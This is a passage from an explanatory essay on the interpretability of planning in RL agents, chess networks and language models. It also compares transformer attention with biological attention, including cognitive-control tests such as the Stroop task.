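Mini and colleagues then subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese. This made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding the vector did not make it more likely to. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner strengthened the agent's tendency to go there, but subtracting it did not weaken that tendency. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, both effects appeared. If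 a single internal quantity set the balance between cheese and corner, each vector should have worked in both directions, so the two tendencies seem to be at least partly separate. The researchers located channels only for the cheese, so it is unclear where the network combines the two tendencies.

### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free network that plays Sokoban well. It runs its three layers three times before every action, and each run is called a tick. The layers keep their activations from one action to the next, so the network can continue earlier computations.

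Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent's behavior as planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

To look for plans, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not. Another did the same for the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. If g is the vector of 32 activations at a square, the probe's score for direction k is

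score(k) = w_k · g

where w_k is a learned vector. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

In some levels, the probes first showed a short route that was blocked, then a longer one that worked. In others, a box's planned target changed. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The plans the probes read became steadily more accurate over those ticks. Accuracy means agreement with what the agent later did, so a plan could score higher because the agent had settled on it rather than because it was better. However, extra time helps this kind of agent solve more levels, and during training that benefit appeared reliably only once the probes could read the plans well.

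### Does the agent use the plan?

Researchers may decode a plan that the network doesn't use. For example, the probe might compute the plan from activations that merely describe the board. Bush and colleagues tested this by training probes directly on the board, and these did much worse than probes trained on the network's activations. A probe that receives one square's activations and has only 160 parameters also has little capacity to compute a plan.

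Another possibility is that the network represents its future moves only as a by-product of a choice made elsewhere. More accurate probes can't rule this out, so the researchers altered the network's represented plan to see whether the agent's behavior changed. They built levels with a short route and a longer one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the longer one. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, the researchers used random vectors of similar length.

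| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent uses the plan. The researchers marked a direction only at the start of the longer route, so the network had to supply the rest. In the examples they show, the probes then decoded a different plan, which suggests that the edit did more than block the next move. The random vectors worked surprisingly often in some cases, but their results varied widely between sets.

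A probe can still mix information that the network uses with information it doesn't. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network of the same design and found that individual channels represent planned moves directly. Probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with those moves. When they tried to change the agent's next action, editing the channels for box movements succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. These are lower partly because the channels for the agent's movements matter only when it isn't pushing a box.

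### How paths grow, shrink and compete

Taufeeque and colleagues call these "path channels". A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board, lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The same procedure lowered it by 10.5% when applied to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when applied to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

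The network's weights show how a path forms. When a level begins, the first layers activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Other weights then extend these short segments. Leaving out the gates that control the network's memory, the support for pushing right at square x is roughly

a × R(square to the left of x) + b × R(square to the right of x) + c × D(square above x) + …

where R and D are the activations of the "right" and "down" channels. A box pushed right from the neighboring square on the left will arrive at x, so the first term continues a path forward from the box. The second extends a path backward from a target. The third lets a path that comes down into x turn right. The weights for turning are smaller than those for going straight, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue in the same direction. Several paths can grow at once, and a complete route forms when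 a segment from a box meets one from a target.

Walls and other obstacles add negative values to the path channels. The weights that extend a promising path also spread these negative values. If a path from a box runs into a wall, the negative value at the wall weakens the last step, then the one before it, and so on back towards the box. Another path can then replace it. This has the effect of backtracking without an explicit decision to abandon the path.

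When two paths give the same box different directions, the short-term channels for those directions inhibit each other at that square. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the activation for "down" is 1.0 and for "right" is 0.9, and that at each tick both are multiplied by 1.2 and then reduced by half of the other's previous value. After three ticks, "down" is at 0.57 and "right" is at 0.08, and after a fourth, "right" is below zero. Both activations fall at first, but the gap between them grows by a factor of 1.7 every tick, so a small lead becomes a clear choice. A softmax does not increase a lead over time.

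The researchers tested this inhibition in a level with two equally good paths, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both paths stayed active. The network also has long-term channels that this inhibition doesn't affect. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the second move can stay in a long-term channel until the first is finished.

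The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. Paths grow only a few squares per tick, so the shorter one usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the other. The agent therefore favors the route that connects first rather than comparing lengths, which the path channels do not encode. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer route.

The researchers also used what they learned about how paths grow to improve the agent. It had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of weights in four more networks trained from different starting points. Their account is partial because they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

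### Looking ahead in chess

The strongest neural chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, normally combines a network with a search program that tries many sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token and gives a probability for every legal move after one pass through its layers. It was trained to imitate the results of an earlier model's searches, whereas the maze and Sokoban agents learned from reward alone.

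In one puzzle, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers used activation patching, replacing some of the network's activations with those from a slightly altered board. They chose alterations that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, to avoid measuring simple pattern recognition.

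Across 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solved, patching the destination square of the third move (counting both players' moves) in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged only 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to 37%.

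One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. The evidence that the network uses this information comes from the patching and the removed attention weight.

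These results concern a single line of play, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 positions in which the network gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the destination of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The value of a later move can therefore affect which first move the network chooses. The fifth and seventh moves also had effects, but these were weaker for more distant moves and depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. For example, L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or applies sophisticated patterns that cover several moves.

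### When the right move loses

A network can use look-ahead and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to show which move the same chess network would choose at each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer favored the correct move but the final layer did not. In 45.6% of these puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate.

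Look-ahead was still working in these positions, since patching the third move's destination again had an unusually large effect. Among cases where look-ahead was present and the correct move was still ahead one layer before the end, removing the single attention weight in L12H12 made the correct move lose its lead 29.9% of the time. In 63.4% of all the puzzles, the correct move was still ahead after the last attention step, so the final MLP layer often changed the outcome.

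The correct move was usually a check or a capture, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. The network instead chose a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Its later layers increasingly favored moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues therefore steered the network to give less weight to these threats, and it then found the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

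On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved without steering, so some of the improvement must come from making the network more aggressive, which helps because so many puzzle solutions are sacrifices. The experiment supports the idea that a preference for safe moves competes with the result of look-ahead, but steering sometimes does more than uncover an answer the network had already found.

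When the researchers ran the search that produces the network's training targets, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the weight, so the training objective doesn't require this override. They suggest that caution works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

### Planned words in language models

A language model outputs one token at a time, but it may prepare for a later one. In rhyming verse, for example, it helps to choose the rhyme before the words that lead up to it. Anthropic researchers reported evidence of planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a newer example. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens already showed "fight."

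When the researchers swapped the lens vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters most because it came before the rhyme. If the representation of "fight" had predicted the rhyme without affecting the output, or had affected only the last word, "coming" should have stayed the same.

The vector for "light" could instead have favored "morning" directly, because the two words often occur together, without the model choosing a word that would lead to the planned rhyme. This is possible because the researchers swapped the vectors at every position, including the one where the model chose "morning". Swapping them only at the start of the line would be a stricter test. Nanda's team also failed to reproduce the planned-rhyme result in Qwen, so it is uncertain how widely the result applies.

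The same researchers tested a choice between two actions. They showed Claude a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. Claude had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and then answer with one letter. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but at its end the lens mainly showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Claude answered A in the first case and B in the second.

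Swapping the two sets of vectors reversed both answers, from A to B in one case and from B to A in the other, so a general preference for one letter can't explain the result. But the prompt had already named the two strategies, so Claude only had to select one, whereas the Sokoban agent had to construct the paths it chose between.

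## Where the comparison with biological attention holds and where it fails

Neuroscientists use "attention" to mean selective processing. The senses take in far more than an animal can use, and only a fraction affects what the animal perceives, remembers and does. An attention head also gives some information more influence than the rest, but the shared name is not evidence that the two work the same way.

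Attention in animals takes several forms. Spatial attention selects a place, and it can do so covertly, without eye movement. *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network* (Chapman and Denison, 2025) recounts an early demonstration by Helmholtz, a founder of perception science. In a dark room, he fixed his eyes on the center of a page, attended to an area off to one side, and lit the page for an instant. He saw groups of letters in that area but did not perceive most of the others, even those close to where he was looking. Feature-based attention selects a property wherever it appears, as when someone scans a street for a red car.

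A second distinction concerns the cause of the selection. Goal-driven attention comes from an internal signal, such as a rule or a motive, while stimulus-driven attention comes from physical properties, such as brightness or sudden movement. *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two appear to involve distinct mechanisms, and that some experiments suggest a person's past selections also influence attention.

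### Competition among neurons

In 1995, Desimone and Duncan proposed the theory of biased competition, in which objects in view compete for representation in the visual system and signals about the current task bias the competition. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024) describe the result in *From Cognition to Computation* as neural activity that favors task-relevant information over its rivals. If a red bar and a green bar both lie in the region that one neuron responds to, they compete even when the viewer has no goal, and the neuron's response to the pair usually falls between its responses to each bar alone. When the viewer is looking for red, the response moves toward the one for the red bar.

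Reynolds and Heeger described this kind of competition mathematically in 2009. In their normalization model, which Chapman and Denison call particularly successful, attention first changes the gain of a neuron (the factor that multiplies its input), and the activity of surrounding neurons then scales the result down. In a simplified form, the response of neuron i is

Rᵢ = AᵢEᵢ / (σ + w₁A₁E₁ + w₂A₂E₂ + …)

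Here Eᵢ is how strongly the stimulus drives the neuron, Aᵢ is the gain from attention, each w is the share that a neuron contributes to the pool, and σ is a constant. The softmax in an attention head gives token i the weight

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Both formulas divide one term by a pooled sum. They become identical if σ is zero, every w is 1, and AᵢEᵢ equals exp(sᵢ). Multiplying a neuron's gain by A then has the same effect as adding ln A to a token's score, so doubling the gain is equivalent to adding about 0.69.

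The constant σ makes the brain's competition depend on the strength of the input. In an example with two neurons, σ and all w's equal 1, and attention doubles the first neuron's gain. If both neurons have a strong drive of 10, the first neuron's response rises by 35% and the second's falls by 32%. If both have a weak drive of 0.1, the first's rises by 85% and the second's falls by only 8%. With softmax, doubling the exponentiated score of one of two equally scored tokens moves their weights from 50% each to 67% and 33%, however high or low the original scores are.

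Some transformers have something like σ, the constant in the denominator of the normalization model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, and an attention sink has almost the same effect. These designs therefore resemble the normalization model more closely than the textbook attention formula does.

Softmax pools the scores that one head computes for one query, over tokens that may be thousands of words apart, whereas the normalization model pools the activity of neurons that respond to nearby parts of the visual field and to similar features. In the model, the gain is a separate input that can change while the stimulus stays the same. A head has no separate gain, because its query determines both which tokens get more weight and how strongly they are weighted. Softmax also produces only the weights for the values, while a normalized response is itself the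 signal that a neuron passes on.

The timing also differs. A transformer computes all the scores, divides once and moves to the next layer. Real neurons take time to respond and keep influencing one another while they do. The formula for Rᵢ leaves out this process and gives only the settled response.

### Five differences, and which transformers they apply to

Human attention has a limited capacity. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people counted basketball passes in a video, and half of them didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. A standard transformer computes keys and values for every token in parallel, so it has no comparable limit on intake beyond the length of the text it can accept. But in DeepSeek-V3.2, the heads in a layer can use only 2,048 earlier tokens, and linear attention compresses the whole text into a fixed-size summary. Even standard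 models may have narrower internal limits, such as the roughly six unrelated words that Claude's J-space seems to hold.

The cortex has extensive feedback from higher areas to lower ones, which a standard transformer lacks while it processes a token. In *The neuroscience of transformers*, König and Negrello (2026) note that inputs from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, make up only about 10 to 15% of the synapses on the cortical neurons that receive them. Most of the rest come from within the cortex, including this feedback. Transformer language models do have access to earlier steps, because their attention heads can read keys and values from every earlier position. The Transmitter's essay *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* is therefore misleading for these models when it describes transformers as lacking any memory of their states from the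 previous step. However, they can't revise those earlier vectors in light of later words. Recurrent networks such as the Sokoban agents are closer to the brain in this respect.

Brains can also hold a goal in continuing activity. Xia and colleagues describe neurons in the frontal eye field, a region that helps control gaze, that keep firing while an animal remembers a location. In one study, all the neurons there that project to the visual cortex had this persistent activity, so a remembered goal may directly influence what the animal sees. A transformer's goal is usually an instruction in the prompt. Unless the designers add a separate memory, attention heads have to fetch that instruction, or something derived from it, at each new position where it matters.

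Zhao and colleagues draw a stronger contrast, claiming that learning alone determines a transformer's attention and that information flows only upward from simple features to complex ones. The first claim doesn't fit the evidence from language models, because the prompt can also change what a head selects, as it did for the answer-selecting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

People detect targets better at an attended location and worse elsewhere than when they spread their attention evenly. A softmax head has a similar tradeoff, but only within that head, since another head in the same layer can still attend to the neglected token. Sparse attention extends the tradeoff to the whole layer. Attention without softmax, such as Ran-Milo's version, can lack this tradeoff.

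The fifth difference is that biological attention is closely tied to movement. Preparing to look at a place improves perception there before the eyes move, and Xia and colleagues review evidence from monkeys, humans, birds and mice that the circuits for controlling gaze help cause goal-driven spatial attention. Primates see sharply only in a small central area, so choosing what to process is closely linked to choosing where to look. Running also affects vision in mice, making the visual cortex respond much more strongly to what the animal sees. A transformer that receives a complete text or image has no sensors to move. Some systems can select their next input by zooming in on part of an image or opening another document, but they do so by producing an output that a separate program carries out, and no circuit links that selection to the weights inside an attention head.

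### Cueing effects in a network without attention

If attention is something an animal does, a network might do it without a component called attention. Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2025) studied this in *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, using image networks that apply the same small filters across the whole picture and have no attention heads.

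The network had to detect a faint tilted line that could appear on the left or right of a noisy image. A box appeared on one side, and when a line was present, it was inside the box 80% of the time. The researchers rewarded only correct detection and gave the network no information about what the box meant. The trained network detected the line more accurately inside the box than outside it, as people do in similar experiments.

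An ideal observer, which uses all the available information as well as possible, would show the same effect. Let L be how much more probable the pixels on one side are if they contain the target than if they don't. The total evidence for a target is then

0.8 × L(side with the box) + 0.2 × L(other side)

Suppose L is 10 where the target is and 1 on the other side. The evidence is 8.2 if the target is in the box and 2.8 if it isn't. The line is equally visible in both cases, but the observer gives more weight to the side where targets usually appear. UCSB's *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* (2025), the research group's own account, reports that the network's accuracy was comparable to such an observer's.

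To find out how the network did it, Srivastava and colleagues characterized all 180,000 units in each of ten trained networks. Units in early layers responded to the line or the box at one place, and units in later layers combined the two. Some units added up evidence from both sides and gave more weight to the cued side, as the ideal observer does. The researchers also found three mechanisms that the ideal observer lacks. These included "location-opponent" units, which responded more to a stimulus on one side and less to a stimulus on the other, and units that mixed summation with opponency, for example by adding up targets across the two sides while treating cues as opposed.

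The last mechanism depends on the rule that sets negative values to zero. Suppose a unit starts at −0.6, the line adds 0.5 and the box adds 0.4. Either one alone leaves the unit below zero, so its output is zero. Together they raise it to 0.3. The unit therefore signals the line only when the box surrounds it, even though the network combines the two inputs only by adding them.

The researchers then reexamined recordings from mice that had done a similar task. The recordings were from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in orienting. They found three types of cell that earlier analyses had not reported: location-summation cells, location-opponent cells, and cells that the cue inhibits. They did not find the mixed type. The successful predictions show that researchers can use the network to work out what to look for in a brain. These predictions are weaker evidence that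 mice use the same computation, because networks and brains could share several response types for different reasons.

Srivastava's group sees the result as a challenge to theories that assume an inner module directs attention. The group points out that bees and archerfish show similar cueing effects without the brain areas that neuroscientists have considered necessary. Chapman and Denison accept that the network explains some effects of long training, but they have two objections to treating it as a general model of attention.

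One difference is that the network lacks flexibility. Someone waiting for a ride can learn the color of the car and start looking for that color at once, without practice. People can also attend to a place before they know what will appear there, or follow an instruction they received earlier. Units that respond to a particular combination of box and line can't do any of this.

Their other objection is that the network lacks true selectivity. In some experiments, a first cue directs attention to one place, the image appears, and a second cue shows exactly which place the person has to report on. The first cue is then no longer useful for working out the answer, so weighting the evidence can't explain an effect. People still do better at the place it indicated and worse elsewhere, which suggests that they initially took in less information from the unattended place. A network without processing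 limits would gain nothing by learning to use the first cue. Chapman and Denison conclude that the cue largely improved the network's decisions and did not change how it represented the image.

These objections apply differently to language models. A transformer can follow a new instruction in its prompt without further training, so it has much of the flexibility that this network lacks. It would probably fail the second test, as the network does, because ordinary attention also has no bottleneck that forces the model to discard part of the input.

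### Can language models ignore a word?

In the Stroop task, a person sees the name of one color printed in another, such as "red" in blue ink, and has to name the ink color. Reading is so automatic that people are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. Psychologists use the task to measure executive control, the ability to follow a goal when a habitual response conflicts with it. A language model has a comparable tendency to read the word, because its training involves far more reading than color naming.

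Patel, Wang and Fan (2026) showed language models images containing lists of up to 40 such words. PNAS Nexus' release *AI fails classic attention test* gives some results for two models from 2024. When the words didn't match their ink colors, GPT-4o named 91% of the colors correctly in lists of five, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on medium lists but fell to 24% at 40 words. TechRadar's report *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives its score at 20 words as 76%. People stay at around 95% even in very long sessions.

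The added difficulty of keeping its place in the image of a long list can't explain most of the model's drop. According to the abstract, reprinted in *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* (Neuroscience News), accuracy remained excellent when words and colors matched, and reading the words was nearly perfect. In *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, Dolan (2026) quotes Patel as saying that accuracy was also nearly perfect for colored strings of X's. The models could find and name the colors unless a conflicting word was present.

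Patel and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025, with a smaller sample, and reported only slight improvements. They attribute the failures to the transformer architecture, which lacks a mechanism for prioritizing competing representations according to a goal. The experiments don't rule out other causes. For example, a model's image encoder may represent a word's meaning much more strongly than its color, and different training could change this without changing the architecture. Patel expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists, but he would regard that as a task-specific skill rather than general control.

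A larger study using only text suggests that model size matters. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models written versions of psychological tests and compared the results with published human data. In their Stroop task, a written label replaced the colored ink. When the word and the color conflicted, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5% for the models and from 97.6% to 92.5% for people. The table compares these results with those from two related tasks. In the flanker task, the participant reports the direction of a central arrow surrounded by others that may point the opposite way. In the go/no-go task, the participant responds to one color and must not respond to another.

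| Measure | Humans | All 54 models | Nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors with conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Flanker: extra errors with conflict | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | 15.9 points |
| Go/no-go: responses that should have been withheld | 21.4% | 25.4% | 0% |

Only three of the nine large models had more Stroop interference than people, and their average excess of 4.3 points is not clearly different from zero. On the go/no-go task, the models outperformed people, though people had to respond under time pressure. A general inability to hold back a response should have produced errors there as well. On the flanker task, however, conflicting arrows increased errors by about 32 points more for models than for people, among the 18 models that did better than chance when all the arrows agreed. *Strong Memory, Weak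 Control* (2025) had earlier found that models were nearly perfect on a flanker task when the letters agreed but only 40 to 60% accurate when they conflicted.

Some apparent failures of control may be misunderstandings of the question. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) asked models "What color is the word in this image?", which can mean either the ink color or the color that the word names. Most models did much worse when the two differed. The size of the drop depended on how specific the question was, but there was a drop with both wordings tested. In *Measuring Cognitive Control* (2025), the performance of 108 models that accept images on three conflict tasks corresponded closely to that of people with limited resources.

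Comparing accuracy alone also leaves out the main human response to conflict, which is to slow down. A standard model that has to answer at once runs the same number of layers whether or not there is a conflict. To take longer over a hard item, it would have to write out intermediate steps or run a program. GPT-5 solved the task perfectly when it used code. Patel considers both methods a way of avoiding the test, like blurring your vision so as not to read the word. This seems right for code but is less clear for written reasoning, because people also use extra time to resolve the conflict.

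Interference can occur even when a model answers correctly. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) gave a familiar word a temporary meaning, for example by defining "doctor" as "forest", and then asked for a related word. The experiment compared the log probabilities of "forest" and "hospital", the familiar associate of "doctor". In one small Gemma model, the log probability of "forest" was higher by 16.6 when the prompt used neutral words in place of "doctor", and by 8.0 when it used "doctor". The model still strongly preferred the right answer, but the old meaning reduced the difference by about half.

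All 11 model settings that Wang tested showed interference on average, ranging from 1.3 to 2.7 in log probability. This lowers the odds of the right answer against the familiar one by a factor of about 4 to 15. Except when the new meaning was the word's opposite, a stronger familiar association produced more interference, much as a stronger reading habit would in the Stroop task.

Wang then used activation patching on the opposites, such as "small" defined as "big", in five small models. Copying activations from the neutral prompt at three positions (the defined word, its new meaning and the later question) restored 92 to 106% of the lost lead. When the activation for the new meaning came from a different example, the familiar answer's logit still fell, but the right answer's logit fell much more than with the matching activation, and less of the lead returned. The models therefore had to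 keep supporting the right answer as well as suppress the familiar one. Descriptions of executive control as pure inhibition leave out that support.

### Grouping instead of attention

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), cited in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026), give another reason to dispute the name "attention". They argue that self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping instead. Grouping means working out which parts of an image belong together, such as the visible pieces of a dog behind a fence, and attention would then select the dog.

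The attention formula makes this plausible. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each as a token. If a head's query and key matrices give high scores to similar patches, each patch of the dog takes in information mainly from other patches of the dog, and their vectors become more alike. The same happens among the patches of the fence. Every patch's attention weights sum to one, so this step alone doesn't favor the dog over the fence. *Perceptual Group Tokenizer* (2023) also supports the connection between attention and grouping. It describes a vision model built entirely from grouping operations and argues that self-attention can emerge from such operations as a special case.

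Not all heads work by similarity, however. The same-set suppression head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to the city that doesn't belong, and the heads that find the correct option in a multiple-choice question match a feature for correctness. When the last position of a prompt takes most of its information from one token that such a head attends to, the head has selected that token, and the selection affects the answer. "Grouping" fits these language heads poorly, though it may describe many heads in vision models well.

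### Transformers as a model of the cortex

König and Negrello defend a closer relation between transformers and brains by comparing a transformer block to a cortical column, a small vertical unit of the cortex with several layers of cells. In their comparison, each column acts as a token. Input from the thalamus enters a middle layer, and that layer's signal to the upper layers supplies the values. Sideways connections between columns carry the keys, and feedback from higher areas carries the queries. A cell that responds most when both signals arrive together would play the role of the dot product. Different groups of cells in a column, which share the same input but have different connections to other columns, would correspond to attention heads.

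The Transmitter's essay describes this kind of mechanism as biologically implausible. Most operations in a neural network multiply activity by fixed weights, but an attention score multiplies one activity by another, which the essay calls awkward to implement with neurons. König and Negrello reply in effect that neuroscience has long used such multiplication to explain how one signal changes the gain of another, as in the normalization model, and that the branches of some cortical cells respond disproportionately to inputs that coincide.

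They call their mapping speculative and don't claim that the cortex computes softmax. They suggest that in early visual areas, long-range connections may fix in advance which columns attend to which, and synchronized rhythms may perform the multiplication. They also set aside differences in timing and feedback by treating the loops in a column as a single finished step. The mapping is flexible enough that it could fit many kinds of circuit, so its value depends on predictions that could fail. One prediction is that cells in the same column should respond alike to simple stimuli but differently during complex tasks, when each group of cells draws on a different context.

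### Whether "attention" names a mechanism

These disagreements partly reflect a dispute within the science of attention. In *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, part of an exchange with the vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz, the philosopher Wayne Wu (2025) agrees with her that researchers should often "ban" the idea of attention as a mechanism, because it is confused and explains little. But he disagrees with her about the source of the crisis, which he thinks lies in the growing number of different and often vaguely specified mechanisms that researchers call attention. He sees attention as something that needs explaining and does not itself explain anything.

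On Wu's view, whether a transformer attends in the psychological sense depends on whether the model as a whole selects information in the way the term describes. An attention head is a precisely defined mechanism, but its name doesn't settle that question. By the same standard, the lack of a dedicated attention component doesn't disqualify the image network of Srivastava and colleagues, although its lack of flexibility might. Xia and colleagues report that different forms of attention in animals rely on partly different circuits. If so, there is no single biological mechanism to compare these models with.
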